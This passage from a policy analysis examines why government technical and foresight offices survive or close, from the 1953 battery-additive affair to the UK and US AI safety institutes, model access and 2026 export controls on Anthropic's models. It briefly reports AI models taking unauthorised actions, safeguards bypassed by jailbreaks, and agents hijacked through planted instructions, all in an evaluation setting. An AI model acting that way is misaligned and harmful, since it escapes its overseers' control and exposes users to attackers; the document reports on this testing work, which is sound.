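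Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked at the office, defended it in an article for the think tank CNAS (2025), crediting it with anticipating China's military challenge several decades early. He isn't a neutral witness, but even if he is right, those forecasts took decades to check. Forecasts that slow to check didn't help the office in a dispute with a defence secretary who had been in the job for less than two months.

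The office had also long depended on personal relationships. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on its founding director, Andrew Marshall, in the early 2000s, according to a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), but other defense secretaries had different priorities.

### The Strategic Futures Group

The Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends* for the National Intelligence Council. On 20 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the group's elimination as part of a restructuring of her office. The office expected the restructuring to cut its own size by more than 40 per cent (ODNI, 2025).

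In a fact sheet on the restructuring, ODNI accused the group of pushing "a partisan political agenda". It said a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* violated professional standards of analysis and conflicted with the president's national security priorities. Former officials were more specific, telling The New York Times that the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to an administration that supports fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* repeats their explanation. Without the draft, outsiders can't tell whether the analysis was poor or the administration just disliked its conclusions.

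ODNI probably didn't close its futures group mainly to save money. It listed savings of between $7 million and $40 million a year from each of four other units, but gave no figure for the futures group. It also planned to move the core work of three of those units to remaining parts of the office, but named no successor for *Global Trends*.

### Why CAISI survived the same year

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided to keep CAISI in June 2025, between the two closures.

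| Office | Main output | Decision in 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment | Classified long-range studies | March: closed | Restored in October with lower rank and a smaller budget |
| CAISI | Model tests and technical guidance | June: kept and renamed | More testing agreements, but repeated changes of director |
| Strategic Futures Group | A public report every four years | August: eliminated | No named successor |

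The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the three offices also differed in other ways. Size is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out. The Office of Net Assessment had about a dozen staff and spent $10 million to $20 million a year, and CAISI's appropriation was $10 million, so closing either one would not have saved the government much.

Industry support is a more serious rival explanation. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and campaign groups, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to make the American institute permanent. The Office of Net Assessment also had supporters at think tanks that did research for it, but Hegseth cancelled their contracts in the same memo that closed the office. Industry support partly overlaps with the hypothesis, however, because companies wanted the institute largely for its technical work.

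Working on competition with China does not reliably protect an office. That competition gave CAISI a task that Lutnick valued, assessing adversaries' AI systems. But Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment even though it had recently been studying a possible war with China.

Different people also made the three decisions. Hegseth and Gabbard each had a political grievance against the office they closed, while Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists before he took office. CAISI's most prominent result, its evaluation of DeepSeek, came out nearly four months after he decided to keep the institute, so it can't have influenced him. He may have expected such results, and the institute had already published joint tests with its British counterpart in late 2024. But nothing he said when he decided to keep it suggests any particular finding saved it.

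### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The same administration's cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) are strong evidence against the hypothesis. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of embarrassing and sometimes deadly weapons failures, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The office assesses whether new weapons work in realistic trials, and Congress uses its reports in deciding what to fund. It therefore has technical output, a basis in statute and a powerful user.

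In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any redundant or "non-statutory" functions and cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report on the cuts by GAO, the congressional auditor, breaks the posts down by subject. Its figures add up to only 89 posts before the order, so they may leave some out, but they show a partial recovery from 30 posts in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026.

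The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in fiscal year 2025. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some procedures. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Hegseth had cut the staff even though their skills were evidently hard to replace.

In July 2026 the office also restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card, which requires an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. That is a real concern for future reports, but adversaries had years to download the old ones. The law requires the office to put its annual reports online,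 according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), and two senior Democrats have demanded an explanation.

Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Military Times he found it "suspicious" that the Pentagon had gutted its testing office before asking for a large increase in spending. He expects parts of Golden Dome, the administration's missile-defence programme, to do badly in tests. His suspicion is reasonable, but his only evidence is the timing. Hegseth said the cuts were meant to save $300 million a year and field weapons faster.

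Hegseth ordered the office to keep the work its statute required and drop other work, which suggests that the statute limited the damage more than the usefulness of the tests did. CAISI has no statute, so it would not have had that protection.

### The battery-additive affair of 1953

The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had tested battery additives since the early 1920s and repeatedly found them useless. In the late 1940s a Californian, Jess Ritchie, began selling one called AD-X2, a packet of salts that was supposed to revive worn-out car batteries. The bureau identified it as a familiar mixture of magnesium and sodium sulphates. It tested the product several times, once with Ritchie, and found no effect. In February 1953 the Post Office relied on those tests when it banned his company from doing business by mail, as the historian Joseph Martin (2025) recounts in *Physics Today*.

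Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He persuaded the Post Office to suspend its ban. In late March one of his assistant secretaries asked the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau had not been objective enough, because it had ignored "the play of the market place".

According to *Acid Test*, Martin's longer study of the affair, dozens of scientific organisations condemned the dismissal and many of the bureau's technical staff threatened to resign. On 17 April, less than three weeks after the news broke, Weeks agreed to let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests.

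At Senate hearings in June, the technical evidence persuaded few of the sceptics. Republican senators thought a laboratory might miss effects that appeared on the road, and that experienced mechanics could not all be wrong about a product they kept buying. Astin answered that a laboratory comparison was more reliable because it controlled the conditions. The bureau's scientists had a possible explanation for the satisfied customers, but Astin would speak only about what he had measured. They suspected that the instructions sold with AD-X2 were responsible, since cleaning a battery's posts and charging it slowly can revive it without any additive.

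In October the academy vindicated the bureau's tests and conduct. Astin, the bureau's director, kept his job until he retired in 1969. But at about the same time, the Post Office cancelled its order against Ritchie's company, partly because the Senate committee considered the product's effectiveness an open question. The bureau's negative finding no longer had any effect on the product. Martin concludes that scientists won by organising rather than by the strength of their factual claims.

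The affair also had lasting consequences. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, lists two high-level inquiries among them and gives the affair as part of the reason 2,000 staff moved to new military laboratories. The programme that put the whole bureau at risk was tiny. Testing for regulators such as the Post Office had cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 per cent of the bureau's spending.

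The same chapter identifies publication as the common element in this dispute and an earlier one over a waterproofing paint called Aquella. In 1945, magazine articles exaggerated the bureau's favourable results, and its director wrote a letter correcting the articles, which the bureau sent to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. After a complaint on behalf of prospective distributors, the commerce secretary retracted the letter, although nobody had challenged the measurements.

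### Three science agencies in the 1990s

The Congress that closed OTA in 1995 also decided the fate of three technical agencies in the Interior Department, and treated each differently.

The Bureau of Mines had studied mine safety and mineral supplies since 1910, but in September 1995 Congress decided to close it. About two-thirds of its programmes by value ended, and roughly 1,000 people lost their jobs. Its mineral statistics went to the US Geological Survey, which still publishes them, and its research on miners' health and safety also continued elsewhere in government. Because users kept the statistics they depended on, they had less reason to defend the bureau.

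The National Biological Service lost its independence in 1996, three years after Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt created it by moving biologists out of other agencies to study the country's plants and animals. Landowners and their allies in Congress feared that its scientists would find endangered species on private land, and that restrictions on using the land would follow. Some of the opposition was therefore to findings the scientists had not yet made. The agency changed its name from the National Biological Survey in 1995, but the opposition continued, and Congress moved most of the biologists into the Geological Survey.

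Republican budget proposals after the 1994 election had listed the Geological Survey for abolition too. It lost several hundred staff but survived, and took over work from both of the others. Its users had unusually practical needs, including river measurements, earthquake monitoring and maps, and state and local governments paid a share of the cost of many river gauges. Its survival is the best evidence here that users who depend on an office can protect it, though the Geological Survey was also far larger than the other two and more than a century old.

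### The institutes' technical output

AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, a program for running AI tests, which it released free in May 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, sets how the model may attempt them (for example, whether it can use a web browser) and chooses a scoring method. Inspect then runs the model and records each step, so testers can compare models from different companies on the same test. A companion library has more than 100 ready-made tests.

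Two well-known American research groups use Inspect, AISI's testing software. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, replaced its own testing software with Inspect. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, uses it to run benchmarks. Both would probably regret AISI's closure, but neither would lose the program, because its open-source licence lets anyone keep and modify the code. They would have to maintain it themselves or find someone else to. Inspect, AISI's most successful product, therefore protects the institute less than the number of users suggests.

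AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on tests of more than 30 models. It found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. AISI's testers also got around the safeguards of every system they examined, which took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The report doesn't name the two models. The Bureau of Standards also had a policy of leaving brand names out of most of its publications, and it got into trouble when people could connect a result with a product.

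An evaluation of a single model has to name that model. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not conclude that Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. A sceptical politician could raise the objection that senators put to Astin, that a laboratory isn't the real world. The objection would have more force against AISI's test, because AISI acknowledges that the lack of defenders limits what the test shows.

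AI companies also cite AISI's work in their system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on AISI's tests for misaligned behaviour. Such a citation is good evidence that the developer received the results, but weaker evidence that it needs the institute, because the developer decides how much to include.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

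CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

- **Capability:** the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
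- **Cost:** one American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.
- **Hijacking:** agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks.
- **Safeguards:** with a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

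Anyone with enough computing power can check the public benchmark results by rerunning them on the same DeepSeek models. Outsiders can't repeat the private tests, and the hijacking took place in simulations. The evaluation would also have shown more about the risks of open weights in general if it had compared DeepSeek's models only with open models from American companies.

DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the day before the evaluation came out, which made the evaluation less timely. It was still useful to people running the older versions, but a company choosing a new model had to guess how far the results applied to V3.2-Exp.

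The identifiable users of CAISI's evaluation were politicians. Lutnick cited it as evidence of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI, and Senator Budd and Representative Khanna later drew on CAISI's work on Chinese models in letters defending the centre. All three welcomed the findings, so their support doesn't show whether technical quality would protect CAISI if it published unwelcome ones.

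A less prominent result was more directly useful. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company could verify the finding immediately and had a strong reason to be grateful, but few voters or members of Congress are likely to have heard of it.

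### Existence, function and independence

Technical work may make outright closure somewhat less likely. The administration closed two advisory offices in 2025 but neither of the technical ones, and the Geological Survey outlasted OTA. The Bureau of Mines is a large exception, since it closed despite 85 years of measurements. The evidence is too limited to show more than a modest advantage.

The case that technical results offer protection is stronger for individual functions than for the offices that perform them. Governments moved mineral statistics, mine-safety research and most of the biologists to other agencies because someone still wanted the work. In a reorganisation, a British minister could likewise give AISI's hacking tests to GCHQ, and other groups could maintain Inspect, even if AISI closed. A government can also leave an office open but reduce its work, as Hegseth did with the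 weapons testers.

None of these cases shows that good results protect an office's independence. Astin's measurements were sound, and Weeks, his minister, tried to remove him because of them. Astin survived because scientists with no stake in battery sales made removing him too damaging for Weeks. A test can give such people something to defend, but it helps the office only if they know about it and are willing to act.

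An unwelcome result can make any office a target. Gabbard cited a draft report when she eliminated a group that had no laboratory. Technical offices face an added danger because their results can cost a particular company money. Ritchie had more reason to fight the Bureau of Standards than any reader had to fight *Global Trends*, and he found a commerce secretary willing to help him. AISI and CAISI test models from companies that are far larger than Ritchie's and already know their ministers.

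## Dependence on AI companies for access and staff

The Bureau of Standards could test AD-X2 without Jess Ritchie's permission because anyone could buy a packet. AISI and CAISI need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the companies that can refuse also employ many of the people the institutes want to hire.

### How voluntary access works

*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, described AISI's testing as a voluntary collaboration with developers before and after release. The government's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are, by their own terms, not legally binding. According to NIST, the 2024 American agreements with the same two companies covered joint research and access to major new models before and after release.

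A developer usually gives the testers online access to a late version of the model, which stays on the developer's computers. The testers report any weaknesses privately, and the developer decides whether to fix them, delay the model or release it anyway. The developer may later summarise the results in its system card, and the institute may publish its own account.

A demanding test needs an AI company's cooperation, and getting the right version of a model for long enough is harder than paying to run it. AISI's latest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, is an example. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI ran it on OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled. The median run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so ten runs would cost about $4,300.

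Developers normally keep a model's weights, training data and source code to themselves. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has offered Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all private evaluators, access to source code, training data and intermediate versions of models where an evaluation requires it. OpenAI chose these evaluators and decides what each one sees. If developers come to prefer evaluators they choose themselves, government institutes could become less important even if no company refuses them access.

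It is hard to trace what developers do with an institute's findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit CAISI with finding any. AISI may have found more, or CAISI may have reported its findings only in private.

Developers get something in return for access. The UK government argued in its founding document for AISI that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a weapon therefore has a reason to ask an institute. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a British minister attributed AISI's early access to developers' respect for it, but three months later a company withheld a model.

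### The withheld Anthropic model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received it for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

British officials were already worried about losing access because the American export controls in June had temporarily cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, says the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk by August.

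Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI threatened national security but could also help to protect it, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. His reply did not explain the missing model. The Cabinet Office said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

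Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, also pointed to GPT-6 Astra in a letter to MPs. He wrote that "trusted relationships" let AISI test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This is a reasonable defence of AISI's coverage, although the range he describes does not cover every model.

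On 24 September, Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI also tested Mythos 5, although that model too was limited to selected American organisations (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). American testers may have finished with those two models before AISI tested them.

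The public evidence doesn't establish that the White House request caused Anthropic's decision. Politico reported only that the company appeared to have complied, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries Bloomberg's report, Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. The request is a better explanation than retaliation because it also covered OpenAI. AISI had recently published an account of Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions, which gave Anthropic a possible motive to retaliate, but no report suggests that it did.

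The White House dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied for the change, which restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

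AISI's 1 December results covered only OpenAI's models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models. It is therefore clearer that OpenAI is still cooperating with AISI than that Anthropic is.

AISI's good reputation with developers could not protect it from a request by the developers' own government. Burnham's recent offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries, announced by 10 Downing Street, has the same weakness, because AISI can teach them its methods but can't promise them access to American models.

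### CAISI's agreements and the missing web page

CAISI is less exposed to foreign governments because most of the leading developers are American. But in May 2026, the same month CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation, according to Transformer.

The removal is poor evidence that the agreements ended. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that its testing continued, and news reports in October still listed the three companies as part of the American system. But the removal does make the agreements harder to monitor. A company can more easily stop providing its models without explanation when its commitment is no longer in public view.

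AISI and CAISI have also agreed to share research and model testing. If a developer denied one institute access, that institute could in principle use the other's results, but only if the other institute's government let it share them.

### Industry support for a larger CAISI

Developers give CAISI, a small office, useful political support when they ask for more money for it, as ABC News reports OpenAI has done. Their lobbyists stay in Washington when administrations change, and the companies can explain from experience what a test found. They also have practical reasons to want CAISI under either party, since it gives them one federal body to deal with and access to government expertise on weapons and hacking.

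The risk is capture, in which companies come to influence the institute that tests them. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government, with a remade safety institute as one possible point of contact. A well-funded CAISI that can't compel companies to do anything would suit a company that wants to avoid a stricter regulator. H.R. 9363 comes close to that design by doubling the centre's budget while keeping its testing voluntary.

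An institute can be captured without anyone falsifying a result. A tester who needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to settle disputes quietly or avoid subjects the developer dislikes. Testers may also hope to work for the company later. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government.

Britain has had a related argument over Matt Clifford, a former adviser to two prime ministers, who took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). The letter concerns ARIA and presents no evidence that Clifford's move affected a model test, but it gives critics a reason to question whether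 officials are independent enough of companies.

There is also evidence against capture, since AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 even though it depended on Anthropic for future models. Not all developers argue for voluntary oversight, either. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Large companies can afford such requirements more easily than small ones, so his proposal isn't necessarily against Anthropic's interests. A company's support is more convincing if it continues after an institute has published something embarrassing about the company.

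### Recruitment and retention

AISI has reported more than 100 technical staff on its website. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but a leading developer can pay several times as much, partly in shares. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's total staff.

Michael Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Short postings bring in people with recent experience of building models, and may attract some who would never accept a long government career. But the institute then has to replace them constantly. If N specialists stay for an average of L years, the number it must hire each year to remain the same size is

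hires per year = N ÷ L

An institute with 100 specialists on two-year tours needs 50 new ones every year, so a six-month hiring freeze would leave it 25 short. With four-year tours, it would need 25 a year, and the same freeze would leave it about 12 short. Short tours also make capture more likely, because a tester in the second year of a two-year tour is probably looking for another job, and the obvious employers are the companies whose models the institute tests.

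Both institutes also rely on a few well-known people. Transformer names Paul Christiano when it describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. At AISI, Jade Leung has left her full-time post, and by October Butcher was describing Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist. AISI still published a difficult new test in December, but the test had taken five months to build, so much of the work predates Leung's departure. The effects of losing senior scientists may take longer to appear.

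CAISI is less able to absorb such losses because it is smaller. The removal of Collin Burns probably also made recruitment harder. An Anthropic researcher considering a job at CAISI now has to wonder whether the White House will object to their having worked at Anthropic, and only a few companies employ the best-qualified candidates.

Reorganisation adds to these problems. A career civil servant may be willing to wait several months to learn who the new manager is, but an AI engineer with an offer from a developer can leave instead. Hogarth's warning about departures therefore applies more strongly to AISI than to most offices. A good test of the warning would be to compare the number of specialists who have left since the July move with the number who left in the same months of 2025.

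### Compulsory access

In April, when asked about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. In November, MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a different conclusion about frontier models. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

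Several jurisdictions already have some compulsory powers, but few cover a model that the developer has yet to release.

| Law | What the authorities can demand | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Documents, access to the model for evaluation, and source code | Not routine; the powers mainly concern models on the EU market |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Security assessments, registration, and details of training data and algorithms | Assessment before launch for services that could influence public opinion |
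| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | Documents and inspections where the ministry suspects a breach | Not routine |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | None |

In October the British government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, with penalties for refusal. Smith's critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) explains that a developer could fall under the clause as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The powers would probably help more with models already in use in Britain than with unreleased ones.

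Smith objects that such rules could delay British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no general law on frontier AI, so its 7 per cent must have other causes. The AI Act could partly explain the EU's extra four percentage points, but other EU technology laws also affect releases.

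Even with a legal power to demand models, Britain might not have obtained Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released it only to American organisations, and would probably have followed the American government's wishes if Britain had demanded the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself acknowledges that most of the advanced developers are American or Chinese and beyond British jurisdiction. The EU is a larger market, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so this didn't test the act's powers.

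Forcing developers to give access could also make them less helpful. A law can require a company to provide a model, but it is harder to require its engineers to explain odd results or prepare a version without safeguards. A company that expects a penalty may have its lawyers check every answer.

The committee's solution is to give the legal powers to a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could delay a model's release or suspend a service, while AISI would supply technical evidence. Developers might remain open with AISI, but only if they trusted it not to pass everything they said to the regulator. A law could set rules for what AISI passes on, and reserve compulsory access for cases where a company refuses to cooperate.

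The United States is in a much better position to compel its own developers, but the House proposals for CAISI rely on voluntary testing and private auditors.

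## Influence on decisions and the role of publication

Access to a model doesn't guarantee an institute any influence, because officials can decide what to do about the model without looking at the test results. "Influence" can mean anything from an adviser skimming a report to a parliament changing a law. The table below ranks these kinds of influence and gives a test for each.

| Step | Test |
|---|---|
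| Being read | People who make the decision, or advise on it, quote the work or describe it accurately |
| Being consulted | Officials asked for the office's view before they decided |
| Changing a decision | Officials were heading for one choice, received the work, and then made a different choice that it supported |
| Changing a budget or rule | A sum of money or a binding text differs from what it would have been without the work |

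Officials may read an office's reports and consult its staff without changing anything as a result. Changing a budget or rule is worth more to an office than changing a single decision, because a budget or rule usually stays in force after the officials involved have left.

### Why credit is hard to assign

A foresight office and a government often react to the same event. A bad flood, for example, can prompt both a study and more spending on flood defences, so the spending may follow the study without resulting from it. Ministers also like to quote reports that support what they have already decided. A report's influence can also go unseen, because a minister who drops a bad idea after reading a warning seldom announces it.

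One way to weigh a piece of evidence is to ask how much likelier it would be if the office's work had mattered:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Pr(evidence if the work mattered) ÷ Pr(evidence if it did not)

Public praise from a minister is weak evidence that a report changed a decision, while a distinctive detail borrowed from the report is strong evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with even odds that the report mattered. If the minister would praise the report 90 per cent of the time when it mattered and 60 per cent when it didn't, praise raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a 60 per cent chance that the report mattered. Suppose instead that the decision includes an unusual condition that appeared only in the report. If that would happen 30 per cent of the time when the report mattered and 3 per cent when it didn't, the odds rise from even to 10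 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance.

Convincing evidence that an office's work influenced a decision would include a dated record of what officials planned before they saw the work, proof of when they received it, and a later change in the plan that matches the work in some specific way. Testimony helps most when it comes from someone with no reason to flatter the office, such as an official who lost the argument.

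### Future Flooding, 2004

The British government's Foresight programme, which the chief scientific adviser oversees, published *Future Flooding* in April 2004. Its researchers combined climate projections with four scenarios for Britain's economy and society, and ran them through a national model of flood risk. At the time, flooding from rivers and the sea caused about £1 billion of damage a year. The researchers estimated that if flood policy stayed the same, annual damage by the 2080s could be from about £1.5 billion to £20 billion.

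The people responsible for flood policy clearly read the study. A minister from the environment department sponsored it, so his officials knew about it before it came out. The department drew on it that July in *Making Space for Water*, a consultation on a new flood strategy for England. After the floods of 2007, Sir Michael Pitt's official review commissioned an update of the study's analysis.

The strategy took a longer view than earlier policy, as the study had recommended. But the consultation appeared only three months after the study, so officials must have started on it before the study came out. Because the two teams were in contact, it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

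The case is weaker for spending. The government planned to raise its annual spending on flood and coastal defence in England from about £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11. Three facts make it unreasonable to credit the study with the whole £200 million:

- Spending had already been rising since severe floods in autumn 2000.
- In 2006, two years after the study, the environment department was short of money and cut the Environment Agency's flood budget by about £15 million.
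- Ministers announced the increase in July 2007, days after widespread flooding in northern England.

The study probably contributed to the increase, since ministers already had its long-term case for spending more when the floods came. No public record shows how much smaller the increase would have been without it.

### The controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which compiles several outlets' coverage, reports that Amazon told senior officials on 11 June that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Administration officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade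 Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes.

On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

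The Commerce Department issued the order, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials involved in the White House's first response to Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

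CAISI could have told officials whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new. Anthropic later compared Fable with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CAISI routinely does such comparisons. There is no public evidence that anyone asked CAISI for one before the order.

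A comparison might not have changed the decision. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of having used the technique, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. A test of the model could not have settled either point. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that almost everything known about the order was second-hand, and that many of the sources had a stake in how people understood it.

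### CAISI's part in lifting the controls

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos again, writing that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, the department lifted the remaining controls. Lutnick posted that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

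Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, Jacobs describes those tests as part of the process that restored access.

This is the best evidence that CAISI affected one of the June decisions. CAISI tested the safeguards in dispute, and the government then did what the results supported. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles were pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, so the controls might have ended at about the same time without CAISI's tests.

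Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. If the researchers had already formed that view of the old safeguards by 12 June, it did not prevent the order.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 25 June several outlets reported that the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* attributes the decision to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

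Officials were worried about hacking, as they had been with Fable. Axios reported that they also wanted time to finish their system for testing models. If that was the main reason, no result from CAISI could have brought the release forward. None of these reports mentions a CAISI finding as a reason for the delay or the later approval.

### Whether "sidelined" is the right word

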